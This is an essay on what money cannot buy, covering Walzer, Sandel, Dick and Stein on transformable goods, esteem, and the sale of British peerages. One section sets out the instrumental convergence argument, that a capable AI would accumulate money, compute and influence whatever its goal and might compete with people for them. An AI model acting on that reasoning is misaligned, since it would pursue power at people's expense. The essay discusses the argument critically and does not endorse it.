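# Goods that cannot be bought, and what they imply about the goals an AI could have

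## Sales that are forbidden and sales that are impossible

Philosophers and social scientists have long asked what money cannot buy, which can mean either what is forbidden to sell or what is impossible to sell. Societies forbid some sales, such as the sale of votes, even though the buyer would get exactly what he paid for. Other sales fail even when they are legal, because the payment spoils what the buyer wanted. Friendship is the standard example, and love, honours and personal achievements raise the same difficulty. Writers disagree about why payment fails in these cases and whether it always does.

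A dispute over a Nobel Peace Prize in January 2026 was about whether an honour can be transferred. On 15 January María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader who had won the 2025 prize, visited the White House and gave her gold medal to US President Donald Trump, whose forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, earlier that month. The medal was framed with an inscription calling it a "Personal Symbol of Gratitude on behalf of the Venezuelan People". According to Arise News' *Nobel Foundation Insists Peace Prize Cannot Be Transferred*, Trump wrote afterwards that Machado had presented him with "her Nobel Peace Prize for the work I have done".

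The Norwegian Nobel Committee, which chooses the winner, replied the next day. Ford (2026) reported in *Title 'inseparably' linked to person, Nobel Institute says* that the statutes let laureates keep, sell or give away the medal, the diploma and the prize money. The committee said the honour itself stays "inseparably linked" to the laureate. On 18 January the Nobel Foundation, which oversees the prizes as a whole, issued its own statement. The text on its *Press Releases* (2026) page cites Alfred Nobel's will, which reserves the prizes for those who "have conferred the greatest benefit to humankind" and specifies who may award each one. According to TheWrap's *Nobel Doubles Down on No-Sharing Peace Prize Stance* (2026), the Foundation concluded that nobody can pass a prize on, "even symbolically".

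Nobel medals had changed hands before. Ford notes that the Norwegian novelist Knut Hamsun gave his to Joseph Goebbels in 1943, but this did not make Goebbels a laureate. Other medals have been auctioned. In *The Nobel Prize committee doesn't want Trump getting one*, Lichtenberg (2026) mentions the physicist Leon Lederman, whose medal helped pay his medical bills, and the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov, whose medal raised $103.5 million for Ukrainian child refugees in 2022.

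Machado took no money and broke no rule, so neither the price nor a prohibition can explain why the title stayed with her. The title records a committee's decision about a particular person, and nothing she and Trump did between themselves could count as changing that decision. A buyer would have to pay the committee for the decision itself. The bribe might well get the buyer a diploma in their own name, but whether it would also get them the honour depends on what they wanted.

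### What a buyer wants

A *good* here is anything a person or agent wants to have, receive or bring about, including honours, relationships and deeds as well as bread and houses. The *satisfaction condition* of a desire or goal is what must be true for it to count as fulfilled. A collector who wants a medal that once belonged to a laureate only needs to own the medal, and he can buy it at auction. Someone who wants to be a laureate needs the committee to have chosen her, and if she wants the honour in the full sense, she probably needs it to have chosen her for the right reasons.

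Satisfaction conditions concern what is true, and a person can be wrong about whether one holds. Suppose a family secretly pays a man to visit their lonely uncle every week. If the uncle wanted company, he has it, but if he wanted a friend, he is mistaken in thinking he has one, however content he is.

*Commodification* means making something available for sale, or valuing it by its price. One can happen without the other, as when an insurer puts a figure on an heirloom that the family would never sell. *Moral Limits of What Exactly* criticizes theorists for using "markets", "putting a price tag" and "buying and selling" interchangeably, and it separates commodification from alienation, marketization and privatization. When payment seems to spoil a good, the cause is usually the purchase itself, though some writers think that merely thinking of the good in terms of its price can spoil it.

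### Walzer's blocked exchanges

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer called the forbidden sales "blocked exchanges", the name most later writers use. His book *Spheres of Justice* (1983) holds that no single rule settles who should get what. Each good has a *social meaning*, a society's shared understanding of what the good is and what it is for, and this meaning determines how it should be distributed. If people understand medical care as something for the sick, then it should be given according to sickness, not wealth. Injustice arises when success in one sphere gives people an advantage in others, and money does this more easily than most goods.

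In *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)*, Walzer asks what money can buy before he asks how much of it each person should have. Every society has *blocked exchanges*, which are sales that it forbids or does not recognise. Walzer contrasts these with what he calls the naive view, that money can get anything. Ecclesiastes expresses this view ("Money answereth all things"), and Marx called money the universal pander because it couples people with goods across every natural and moral barrier.

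*Spheres of Justice #6* (merjet46, 2019), a blogger's notes on the book, covers most of the long list. Nobody may buy human beings or political office, or pay to escape military service or jury duty. Citizens may not sell their votes, nor officials their decisions. Criminal justice, police protection and basic education are not for sale. Neither are freedom of speech, press, religion and assembly, or the rights to marry, have children and leave the community. The list also includes love, friendship, and many prizes and honours, from the Congressional Medal of Honor to a sports league's most valuable player award. The remaining items are sales that the criminal law punishes, such as murder for hire and blackmail.

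Most of these sales would go through if nobody stopped them. During the American Civil War, for example, a drafted man could legally hire another to fight in his place. Sandel (2005), in a lecture on the moral limits of markets, recalls that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie reportedly did so for about $300. The purchase may have been shameful, but it kept Carnegie at home. Slaveholders also got the labour they paid for, which is a large part of why slavery needed abolishing.

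Honours, love and friendship would remain impossible to buy even if a legislature repealed any rules against buying them. Yet Walzer lists friendship alongside jury duty, as though the same obstacle prevented the sale of both.

The mixture matters little for Walzer's purpose, which is to limit what the rich can do to everyone else. In an interview in *The Free Market and Morality*, he says that money would be harmless if it bought only rare books and gourmet dinners, but that people should not be able to buy Ivy League places for their children, justice in the courts, political influence, or expensive medical care that others cannot get. Money can buy everything on this shorter list, and he would like to stop it. Friendship is not on the list, and a reformer would have no reason to add it, since money cannot buy it.

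Mixing forbidden sales with impossible ones matters more to anyone who wants an explanation. In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) objects that Walzer should not have sorted goods chiefly by whether they exchange for money. He offers another account of why some monetary transactions are wrong, and he thinks people should question the meanings of goods instead of accepting them as they stand. Part of that objection also applies to impossible sales. Learning that a society's shared understanding puts friendship outside the market tells us something about the society, but it does not yet explain why a person who ignored that understanding and paid anyway would not gain a friend.

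### A vote, a kidney and a friend

Votes are the clearest case of a sale that would work but that the law bans. The political economist Michael Munger argues in Cato Unbound's *Are Rossman's Obfuscation Mechanisms Cynical, or the Best Available Compromise?* (2016) that, moral qualms aside, trading a vote for five dollars and a turkey could leave both parties better off, since one vote is of little use to the voter but a corrupt politician can do a great deal with many. A bought vote counts as much as any other. Besides the law, the secret ballot gets in the way, because the voter marks a standard paper in private and the buyer cannot check that he got what he paid for. This obstacle is practical, and a photograph of the marked paper would partly remove it. The obstacle to buying friendship is different, because no amount of proof would make a paid companion a friend.

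A transplant patient who buys a kidney gets what he needs, so the dispute is about whether the sale wrongs someone or degrades something. Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, distinguishes two objections. The first is coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has not chosen freely in any meaningful sense, and the remedy, at least in principle, is a society where no one is that desperate. The second, which he calls the argument from corruption, is that the human body should not be treated as a stock of spare parts, so the sale is wrong for rich and poor alike. People who reject that view of the body will not see any degradation. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025), an article on commodification and exploitation, describes theories of this second kind as holding that certain markets are objectionable because of the type of good on sale, whether or not everyone involved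 acted autonomously.

Whichever complaint one accepts, a bought kidney, given a good match, works as well as a donated one. In his best-known contrast, Sandel compares this with friendship. In a 2012 essay in Boston Review, he imagines a person who wants more friends and thinks of buying some. He could hire people to do much of what friends do, such as collecting the post while he is away, minding the children at short notice and listening to his troubles. For a while he could even have rented attractive "friends" for his Facebook page at 99 cents each per month, from a site that later closed because it had used models' photographs without permission. None of this gets him a friend. The money, Sandel writes, "dissolves" the friendship, "or turns it into something else". The philosopher David Dick has developed this thought into a theory of *transformable goods*.

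Sandel groups the Nobel Prize with friendship as something money cannot buy. In the 2005 lecture he said the same of the Most Valuable Player award in baseball's American League. A rich fan could buy the trophy from a willing winner, but not the award. In the Boston Review essay he imagines the Nobel authorities openly auctioning one prize each year, and argues that the bought award would still not be the real thing. This is a stronger claim than the Foundation's, which was that a laureate cannot pass the title on. Sandel claims that even the people with authority to grant the title could not sell the honour that goes with it.

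Sandel softens this contrast by describing goods that fall between the friend and the kidney, which can be bought but lose some of their value when they are. One website sells custom best man's speeches for $149. Such a speech may move the couple to tears, but most couples would think less of it if they learned where it came from. Sandel argues that buying these goods displaces the attitudes that gave them their point, and he suspects that something similar is wrong with the more controversial sales.

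Sandel's most instructive example is college admission, because a place at an elite university is both a form of recognition and a route to an education and a career. He recalls a newspaper report that Duke University had set aside a hundred places for the children of families rich enough to make large donations. Duke acknowledged the practice, suffered some embarrassment, and finished a campaign that raised two billion dollars. Families that wanted the education got it, but those that wanted proof of their child's merit got, at best, something that would pass for it while the arrangement stayed quiet. So it can be misleading to ask whether admission as such is for sale. The answer depends on what would satisfy the particular desire, since a payment that secures an education can also defeat a family's desire for proof of merit.

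The Cato Institute's *Book Review What Money Can't Buy* complains that Sandel's book *What Money Can't Buy* does not deliver what its title promises, and argues instead that certain sales are possible but immoral. The complaint has some merit. Sandel is asking where markets belong, so he has reason to dwell on what kidneys and friends have in common. Their difference matters more to somebody who wants to know what an agent can get by paying. Buying a kidney or a vote may be wrong, but the buyer still gets it, which is not true of someone who tries to buy a friend.

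### Why the failed sales bear on AI

The failed sales matter for artificial intelligence because they bear on a common argument about what AI systems would want. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Resources* are money, computing power, influence and other means that serve many different ends. According to the argument, resources help with almost any final goal, so a capable AI system would have reason to gather them whatever its developers had trained it to pursue, and might then compete with people for them. Researchers call the underlying thesis instrumental convergence. The argument applies clearly to a system whose goal is to manufacture something or prove theorems, since more money and computers would help it produce more, but less clearly to a system that wants an honour it has earned or a friendship that someone gives freely. If such a system bought the honour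 or friendship outright, it would fail to achieve its goal, because the honour would not be earned or the friendship freely given. Goals of this kind look like exceptions to the argument, although a system that cannot buy a friend might still want money to travel to meet one.

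## The view that payment turns some goods into something else

Sandel claims in his Boston Review essay that an auctioned Nobel Prize would not be the real thing. Stein (2022), in *Individuating Goods on Markets with a View Towards Ethics and Economics*, reads this as a claim about an essential property, one that a thing cannot lose without ceasing to be what it is. A Nobel medal could contain less gold and still be a Nobel medal, but on Sandel's view a prize that went to the highest bidder, whatever he had achieved, would not be a Nobel Prize.

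This explanation leads to an argument about which properties are essential, which Stein would rather avoid. It is also incomplete, because even if Sandel is right about the prize, some people may want one without caring about merit, and his account doesn't address whether they could buy what they want.

### Dick's transformable goods

David Dick, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, based the explanation on the person who wants the prize rather than on the prize itself. According to Stein's summary, Dick's 2017 paper defines a good as *transformable* if and only if acquiring it by certain means changes its character so that it no longer satisfies the desires of the agent who acquires it.

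On Dick's account, payment can change a medal without changing the gold, because people value transformable goods "at least in part, for a relationship to something else". A thing can lose such a relationship without changing in itself, much as a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies on another continent. The prize matters to most people because of its relationship to the winner's work, and an auction removes that relationship.

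Dick therefore sets two conditions. The good must have a relationship that cannot, or might not, survive an exchange for money, and somebody must value the good at least partly for that relationship. Many relationships do survive a sale. Stein mentions the guitar that Carlos Santana played at Woodstock, one of many Gibson SG Specials. A collector who wants that exact guitar values it for its relationship to a concert in 1969, and he can buy it because the sale doesn't change who played it there.

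Payment always defeats the desire for an *invariably* transformable good, but defeats the desire for a *variably* transformable good only in some transactions. A patient who wants a nurse who cares about him probably wants a variably transformable good, since some paid nurses come to care about their patients and others do not.

According to Dick, whether a good is transformable depends on who values it and why. In his example, the Nobel Prize is invariably transformable for a person who cares about its "strict and exclusive relationship to honor". Someone who values it for another reason may be able to buy it. Suppose two brothers each bribe an official for a knighthood on the same terms. The brother who wants better restaurant tables gets what he paid for, but the one who wants his country to have honoured him does not.

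### Sally, Timmy and Ron

Stein accepts most of this but thinks Dick has misdescribed what a good is. He starts with a used car that Al, a teenager, wants to drive and Bob, a scrap dealer, wants to strip. They bid against each other because in one sense they want the same thing, but in another sense they want different things.

To keep both senses, Stein defines a good as a pair, G(x, φ), where x is an object and φ is the description under which somebody wants it. Al wants the car as something to drive and Bob wants it as scrap, so their pairs have the same object but different descriptions. If a third bidder, Cathy, also wants the car for scrap, she and Bob want the same good. Getting x fulfils the desire only if φ is true of x once the person has it.

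Stein then imagines three people who want a Nobel Prize, x. Sally wants it as recognition of her accomplishments in chemistry (φ), so her good is G(x, φ). Timmy believes it would make his father proud, so his good is G(x, π). Ron wants to melt the medal down for cufflinks, so his good is G(x, ψ). Now suppose the prize goes on sale.

Sally gains nothing by buying the prize. It would show only that she had the money instead of recognising her chemistry, so φ would be false of it. Ron doesn't have this problem, because buying gold doesn't change its physical properties, such as its melting point.

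If Timmy's father would be proud of any son whose name appeared among the laureates, however it got there, then buying a Nobel would work. Stein points out that if other awards would impress his father just as much, the rational thing is to buy the cheapest. Timmy could also split the cost of the Nobel with Ron, who would take the medal while Timmy took the Wikipedia entry.

But the father might be proud only of a prize that his son had earned. Timmy could still get what he wants by hiding the sale, because he wants his father to feel proud, and a deceived father can feel proud. If Timmy instead wanted his father to have good reason to be proud, he would be no better off than Sally. Stein also considers a "depressing world" in which even a genuine Nobel would not impress the father. He calls Timmy's good impossible in that world, rather than transformable, because payment is not what prevents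 Timmy from getting it.

As Stein reads Dick, Sally, Timmy and Ron want three different goods, one for each description. Stein objects that a description is not the thing it describes and that one thing can have many descriptions, so the difference between Sally's description and Timmy's does not show that they want two things. Counting goods by descriptions alone also fails to account for competition between buyers. Al has a reason to push the price of the car slightly above that of some undrivable wreck, so that Bob buys the wreck instead, and this makes sense only if Al and Bob are bidding for the same object.

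The car supports this argument better than the Nobel does, because there is only one car, and Bob cannot scrap it while Al drives it. The Nobel Prize is less clearly a single object, because a laureate can part with the medal but not the title, as Machado's gift to Trump showed. Ron could buy his cufflinks from any willing laureate without affecting Sally's chances. In any case, Stein grants that he and Dick count the same goods as transformable, and says they have no disagreement if Dick meant to explain only those goods rather than goods in general. In practice, the pairs help show what goes wrong: the buyer has x, but φ is not true of it.

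### Excluded means

In general, a means is an *excluded means* for a good G(x, φ) if acquiring x by that means makes φ false. Bribing the committee is an excluded means for Sally but not for Ron.

The test also applies to means other than payment. If Sally stole a medal, or threatened the committee members until they voted for her, she would have no more recognition for her chemistry than if she had paid. Fraud would fail too, though she might be the only person who knew. If she fabricated her data and the committee voted for her in good faith, she would have the medal, the title and sincere admiration, but not the recognition she wanted, because there would be no accomplishment to recognise. Her prize would be a *counterfeit*, something that looks like the good but came about through excluded means.

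The test requires that the means *make* the description false. In another of Stein's examples, Ponce de León wants the Fountain of Youth. He cannot get it because no such fountain exists, not because paying would spoil it. A means is excluded only if it spoils something the agent could in principle have had in another way.

Spending can also help someone obtain a good without spoiling it. The Cato Institute's reviewer of Sandel's book agrees that money cannot buy love or friendship but adds that "a little money does help to get useful introductions". Paying for an introduction is an *enabling means*, which raises the chance of getting a good but does not itself produce it. Sally can likewise pay for tuition, reagents and a well-equipped laboratory, because a prize for the work she does there would still be a prize for chemistry.

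Lobbying is harder to classify, and Stein mentions in passing that campaigning for awards may cast some doubt on Sandel's claim. φ remains true if a campaign gets the committee to read Sally's papers, but not if it gets them to vote for her without reading them. A real campaign might do some of both.

### Goods that a sale destroys and goods that it damages

Other writers place the obstacle in the good itself. Lis-Clarke (2026), in *Money, markets and meaning*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, takes up J. S. Taylor's 2018 term *monetarily inalienable*, which describes goods whose nature precludes buying and selling them. The term is easily confused with Radin's older legal term from *Market-Inalienability*, which describes a thing that "is not to be sold". A kidney may be market-inalienable in Radin's sense, but it is not monetarily inalienable, because nothing in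 its nature precludes its sale.

Lis-Clarke sorts the objections to commodification that appeal to a good's meaning into four types. Three concern sales that can happen but perhaps should not, because they may express a bad attitude towards the good, crowd out other ways of valuing it, or transform it into something less valuable. The other, which he calls the Conceptual Error Objection, is that some sales cannot happen at all, because a bought thing would no longer count as a good of that kind. He writes that if he bribed the Nobel committee, he could not rightfully claim the honour that goes with the award. Despite their name, Dick's invariably transformable goods belong under this objection, since Lis-Clarke's Transformation Objection is about goods that remain the same kind of good after a sale but become less valuable.

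Several things can prevent a sale. Lis-Clarke notes that nobody can secure ownership of the air we breathe or hand over a dream or a memory. New laws or technology can remove some of these obstacles, as when intellectual property law made it possible to own a novel idea. Conceptual error covers only goods such as love and friendship that no new law or technology could make saleable.

He illustrates damage short of destruction with an imagined community library that introduces a small annual fee and a charge for each book. The collection stays the same and nobody stops coming. It is still a library, but it is no longer free to everyone, and users who valued that have lost something. He also cites Fred Hirsch, who discussed British hostility to museum charges in the 1970s. Hirsch suggested that some visitors lost more than the ten pence they were charged, because they had enjoyed the museum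 as common property, open to all.

Stein's pairs suggest that the same payment can damage a good for one person and destroy it for another. People often want one thing under several descriptions. A visitor may want the museum both as a place to see paintings and as common property, open to all. The entrance fee makes only the second description false, so it damages the good for her, but it would destroy the good for someone who cared only about the common property. Sandel's ghostwritten wedding speech is damaged in the same way, since only the description "written by our friend" is false of it.

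Lis-Clarke asks whether a thing is still the same kind of thing once it has been paid for. That test suits a debate about whether museums should charge, but going through a particular buyer's descriptions one at a time is a safer way to predict what that buyer will get.

### Are the cases too easy?

Some specialists think that goods money cannot buy deserve little attention. In *Contested Markets and Commodification*, the introduction to a handbook, Panitch and Bertrand (2023) define a field they call commodification studies, which examines why people can give away some things, such as organs, sex and emissions, but not sell them. According to Lis-Clarke, they treat unbuyable goods as "easy" cases and deny that these are contested commodities.

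Lis-Clarke calls this dismissal hasty. He replies that writers on markets often observe that some goods inherently cannot be bought, but that few, with the notable exceptions of Dick and Taylor, have explored what those goods have in common. He leaves the question aside himself because it is beyond the scope of his thesis.

Panitch and Bertrand are right that there is little here for a legislature to decide, since nobody campaigns to legalise buying friends. But people can agree that a sale fails and still disagree about why. The field's defining question, why someone may give away something such as a kidney but not sell it, also fits these goods badly. A laureate cannot give away her title, and nobody can give a friendship to a third person, so the contrast between gift and sale explains little about them. It is also not always obvious whether a purchase would fail, as the case of Timmy's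 father shows.

### Could anything be made unbuyable?

A more serious objection is that the theory counts too many goods as transformable. Suppose a man wants a loaf of bread under the description "bread that nobody paid for". Buying the loaf makes the description false, so payment is an excluded means and the loaf is invariably transformable for him. Any good G(x, φ) can be made impossible to buy in the same way, by adding "and not bought" to φ. If a loaf of bread can qualify this easily, then calling the Nobel Prize transformable does not explain much about it.

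Dick and Stein could accept this result, because both let the agent's own desires settle what would count as success. Such desires are not always silly. Many people prefer a present that the giver made. Lis-Clarke also argues that when people understand blood as a "gift of life", in Titmuss's phrase, being freely given is one of its properties. He admits that it takes little to transform a good in this way. One of his examples is a pub in Fitzroy North, Melbourne, whose patrons were outraged by a proposal to charge a small fee for playing pool.

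Sally differs from the man with the loaf because her description of what she wants does not mention money. She wants recognition of her work, and a bought prize would not give her that. For the same reason, her description excludes a prize obtained through theft, threats or forged data, and even one meant for another chemist and sent to her through a clerical error, though in that case nobody paid or cheated. In none of these cases would she have received the prize for good work in chemistry. The man with the loaf rules out only buying. He could steal the bread and be satisfied, and he might be unable to explain why theft is acceptable when payment is not.

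The pub's patrons fall somewhere in between. If they wanted a pool table that was open to anyone who walked in, a members-only rule would have spoiled it just as a fee did. They would then have a reason to object to the fee, but one that concerns how a pub should treat people and has little to do with pool.

Even Sally's case needs the further premise that a prize recognises a piece of work only if the committee awarded it because of that work. A cynic could maintain that a prize honours whomever the committee names, for whatever reason. Neither Dick's definition nor Stein's notation can settle that dispute, because it is about honours, not goods in general. Sally's premise also would not explain why a paid companion is not a friend, since people do not usually befriend someone as a reward for good work.

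## Honours and esteem: the view that they must be deserved

On the standard view, an honour is an institution's public statement that someone merits it, and paying the institution does not give the buyer any merit. This is the usual answer to the cynic who thinks that a prize honours whomever the committee names. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are there some things money shouldn't buy?* (2015), a blog post on Sandel's arguments, uses the term *honorific goods* for things that people grant in recognition of an achievement or ability, and that lose their value when granted for anything else. The author, a university lecturer tired of marking, jokes about auctioning a fixed quota of first-class grades to his students. The winning bidders would have firsts on their transcripts, but those grades would not reflect the quality of their essays.

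Some defenders of free exchange accept this. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, agrees that a broad class of "merit goods" loses all its value if people buy and sell them. Krawiec (2026), in *Taboo and Repugnant Roundup (Week of 1/12/26)*, connects the Nobel Committee's reply to Trump with the corruption arguments of Sandel and Radin. The view that honours are statements assumes less than those arguments do, because someone can recognise that a bought transcript is inaccurate without thinking that money degrades anything.

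The cynic is partly right that honours can be bought. When a football referee awards a goal, it counts even if the ball never crossed the line, though in awarding it he also judges that the ball did. Similarly, a prize committee makes someone a laureate by naming her, and in doing so it vouches for her work. A bribe can buy the title, because that depends only on the committee's decision, but it cannot make the work any better.

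A bought honour can still be partly true as a statement about the winner. Suppose the best chemist of the year doubts her chances and bribes the committee, which gives her the prize without reading her papers. The prize correctly implies that her work deserves it. But people also take an award to mean that the committee judged the work and chose the winner because of it. That is false here, so she got the title without the recognition she deserved. A bought honour therefore always misrepresents why the committee chose the winner, and it usually misrepresents the winner's merit as well.

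### Why nobody can sell their esteem

Honours are given by institutions, whereas esteem is an attitude people hold. A whole town may esteem a nurse who never receives a medal, and a person may be knighted without being esteemed by anyone. Many people want honours mainly for the esteem they hope will follow. Esteem is harder to buy, because a committee can decide to award a medal but people can't simply decide to esteem someone.

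The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit explain the difficulty in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000). They first argue that esteem has two features of a tradable good. People are willing to give up other things for it, and it is scarce, because we judge people partly by comparison with others. For example, where most dog owners clean up after their dogs, an owner gets little credit for doing so and a good deal of blame for not doing so. As more people compete for esteem in some area, the standard rises and each has to do more to get it.

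But people cannot trade esteem as they trade bread, because they don't control it. A listener can decide whether to pay attention to a pianist, but he cannot decide to think that she played well. If he offered to admire her for fifty pounds, she would know that she was buying compliments, not admiration. She also cannot transfer the admiration she already has to someone else, because her admirers may never have heard of him or may dislike him. In the summary of their later book, *The Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit call esteem an "untradable commodity".

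Money can still buy services that tend to produce esteem, and Brennan and Pettit describe three. The first is attention, as when a critic agrees to read a novelist's best book instead of her embarrassing early work. The second is testimony, which includes praising someone to others and keeping quiet about their failures. The third is association, as when a Nobel laureate takes on a collaborator and so lends him some of her standing.

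Paying for attention is an enabling means, in the sense used earlier, because the critic who reads the book still forms his own opinion of it. Paid testimony, however, works only on people who believe it is sincere. If readers know that a publisher paid a professor to praise a book, the praise does little for the book and may harm the professor. Brennan and Pettit conclude that trading these services openly risks making them useless, and that a deliberate trade usually has to stay hidden.

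They also describe a more innocent kind of exchange, which they call *virtual*. Two researchers praise each other's papers because they think the papers are good. Neither is seeking praise in return, but if one stopped reciprocating, the other would probably drift towards more appreciative colleagues. The returns therefore help to explain whom each researcher praises, even though the praise is sincere.

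Hidden payment affects esteem and honours differently. A reader fooled by a paid review really does admire the author, just as Timmy's deceived father really would feel proud. But fooling the public does not make a bribed committee's judgement any more genuine.

### Trying to impress

Brennan and Pettit consider a second obstacle, unrelated to money. They quote the political theorist Jon Elster's axiom that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". The axiom holds best for virtues. If a man gives to beggars only when his colleagues are watching, his gifts are poor evidence of generosity, and colleagues who realise this will think less of him.

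The axiom is much weaker for skills. A pianist plainly showing off may seem vain, but she can still play. Brennan and Pettit add that most people don't object to a moderate wish for approval, and would be rather alarmed by someone wholly indifferent to others' opinions. Even strong vanity may count for little beside what a person does. They suppose that Oskar Schindler rescued his Jewish workers partly because he could not bear their low opinion of him. We would still think far better of him than of a less vain man who did nothing.

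Elster's axiom is part of a larger theory. In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, a chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) discusses mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. His example is spontaneity. Someone who sets out to be spontaneous is following a plan, and so is not being spontaneous. Elster describes two mistakes about such states. The "moral fallacy" is to try to bring one about because it would be useful or desirable. The "intellectual fallacy" is to infer that someone in such a state aimed at it, when being in that state is a sign that they did not.

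Aiming at an honour does not usually spoil it, but using the wrong means does. A sprinter can think about an Olympic gold medal every day for four years and fully deserve it when she wins, as long as she does not win by, say, paying her rivals to slow down. Sally can want her Nobel Prize just as openly. Elster's states are different because people cannot reach them by aiming at them, whatever means they use.

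Sleep shows that, conversely, money can sometimes buy a good that effort can't secure. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake, but he can buy a sleeping pill. Because the pill lets him bring about sleep on purpose, sleep is at most a borderline case of an essential by-product.

Esteem for virtue is closer to Elster's states, but trying to get it does not always fail. Someone who tries to be spontaneous fails because of his own intention, even if nobody else detects it, whereas the man with the beggars fails only if his colleagues guess what he is doing. A better actor would get their esteem without deserving it.

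### The market in British peerages

Britain had a market in honours for centuries, which seems to contradict the view that nobody can buy one. A peerage carries a title such as Lord or Baroness, and the peerages that British governments now award also bring a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. Mell, Radford and Thévoz (2015), in *Is There a Market for Peerages?*, recount that James I, who wanted revenue without asking Parliament for it, sent agents around the counties to sell honours and planned his annual spending around the expected sales. Governments did not begin to award peerages for deeds rather than for money alone until the early nineteenth century, and people did not come to think of selling them as wrong until the Victorian period.

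This history fits the view that honours are statements. A Jacobean buyer got high rank, which was probably what he wanted, and few people would have taken his title as evidence of distinguished service. Selling a peerage became deceptive only once people took a peerage as a sign of something other than wealth.

The best-known sales took place under David Lloyd George, prime minister from 1916 to 1922, who had no established party machine to pay for his campaigns. Mell and colleagues write that the sales involved a catalogue with prices, and that in 1922 a peerage reportedly cost at least £40,000, or about £1.7 million in 2015 money. They add that Lloyd George awarded only 82 peerages, though writers often credit him with selling as many as 120, and that historical research suggests money played a part in no more than fourteen. Conservative leaders had nominated eight of those fourteen. Lloyd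 George also sold a great many lesser honours.

After a Royal Commission, Parliament made the trade in honours a crime in the Honours (Prevention of Abuses) Act 1925. One person has been convicted under it, the honours broker Maundy Gregory, in 1933. Green (2021) explains in *Why is it so difficult to prosecute for the sale and purchase of peerages* that prosecutors have to show intention, which is difficult if everyone avoids a paper trail and gets the "nods-and-winks" in the right order. He calls the Act "an ornament, not an instrument" and thinks it prevents only an open market like Lloyd George's.

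In 2006, observers noticed that every donor who had given the Labour Party more than £1 million since 1997 had been offered a knighthood or a peerage. The police investigated and found too little evidence to prosecute anyone.

Because court cases were so rare, Mell, Radford and Thévoz looked for a pattern in the donations. The published version of their study, *'Lordy Me!' Can donations buy you a British peerage?* (Radford, Mell and Thévoz, 2019), covers all 303 people whom parties and other bodies nominated for peerages between 2005 and 2014. They added up donations made since 2001 by each nominee, their immediate family and any business they controlled. They separated the "usual suspects", such as former members of Parliament, senior party staff and council leaders, from everyone else. They left out seven nominees from small parties, all of them usual suspects.

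The 204 remaining usual suspects had given about £735,000 between them, in 2014 prices, and the 92 others had given £33.8 million. The gap in donations was large among the nominees of all three main parties. It was not statistically significant among crossbenchers, who belong to no party and are mostly nominated by an independent commission. We would expect this pattern if party leaders were rewarding donors, although only nine crossbenchers were outside the usual suspects, too few to show much.

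Radford and colleagues also looked at 779 "big donors" who had made at least one donation of £30,000 or more to a main party. Parties had nominated 26 of them. A random sample of 779 of the parties' 383,800 members would be expected to include fewer than one nominee, and the chance of it including 26 was about 9 in 10³⁷. The researchers compare this to winning the National Lottery jackpot five times in a row.

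That figure rules out coincidence, but it is weaker evidence that peerages are sold than it looks, because hardly anyone thinks that donors are a random sample of party members. Radford and colleagues say that they have not proved that parties sell peerages. A successful businesswoman may have expertise that the Lords could use, an interest in politics, and enough money to support a party she believes in, and she might then receive a peerage for her expertise. In their data, money was also neither necessary nor sufficient. Only 27 of the 92 outsiders had given £200,000 or more, and about 750 of the big donors, a group that includes organisations, got no peerage in those years.

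More recent figures show a similar pattern. According to Transparency International UK's *Reducing Corruption Risks In A Reformed House Of Lords* (2024), 68 of the 284 people whom parties nominated between 2013 and 2023 were donors, and they had given more than £58 million. Twelve of them gave £54 million of that. In its summary of the research, Transparency International UK calls the correlation "striking" but does not call it proof.

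### What the buyers got, and why they kept quiet

Anyone who did buy a peerage got a lot for the money. A peer who paid for a seat can speak and vote on laws just as a retired judge can, and can use the title Lord, which seems to be what many people want. Lord Razzall, for many years the treasurer of the Liberal Democrats, said that about once a month someone would offer a large donation in the hope of a title. Buyers may also have gained the respect of people who didn't know about the payment. The only thing they couldn't buy was a party leader's honest judgement that they had earned the peerage.

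Fear of prosecution partly explains why the trade is secret. Razzall refused to give the police any names. But the law cannot fully explain the secrecy, because people complained about Lloyd George before the Act existed, and according to Mell and colleagues they objected mainly to how flagrantly he sold honours. Honorary degrees are better evidence of this, since a university can generally give one to a donor without breaking any law. Philosophical Disquisitions observes that universities never give the donation as the reason and always cite a contribution to business or public life.

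Keeping the sale of an honour secret makes sense if buyer and seller both depend on other people believing that the honour reflects merit. A bought peerage can pass for an earned one because other peers earned theirs. Once the prices are public, a new title mostly shows that its holder could afford it. An award for being rich would be an exception, since its organisers could sell it openly without misleading anyone.

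Secret sales also harm people who paid nothing, because the public can't tell who paid. In a letter to *The Times* in 1917, Walter Hazell wondered how many honours had been given for money, how many for public service, and how many for a mixture of both, and concluded that "no man can tell, but we can all guess". His doubt would have extended even to a peer who had spent thirty years running hospitals.

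Not every buyer cares about secrecy. According to one of the three researchers who studied the donations, a peer boasted during a job interview that he had bought his title. He may have wanted only the seat and the rank, or been proud that he managed to buy them. Either way, he evidently did not need others to think he deserved the title.

### The World Ethics Prize

In the sales considered so far, money replaces merit. Jason Brennan (not the Brennan who wrote on esteem) and Peter Jaworski give an example of a prize that requires both money and merit. The example came out of a dispute over their book *Markets Without Limits*. In *What Limits Should Markets be Without?*, Taylor (2016) argued that the book contained three defences of commodification and that two of them were open to counterexamples. One of his arguments was that nobody can buy a Nobel Prize, because it must go to someone who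 merits it.

In *Are there any (real) goods that you can't simply buy?*, a post on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, Taylor describes how Brennan and Jaworski respond with an imagined example. The Order of the Sisters of the Divine Rose gives an annual World Ethics Prize to the person who most deserves moral praise. To receive it, that person must first donate $100,000 to a charity of their choice. If they don't, nobody gets the prize that year. Because the winner has to pay, she seems to have bought the prize, yet it is still a genuine prize.

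Taylor sees the appeal of this argument but is not convinced. He suggests that a person buys something only if the payment is enough on its own to get it, as with a piece of cheddar. He then asks readers for real examples of goods that people clearly buy but can get only if they also meet some other condition.

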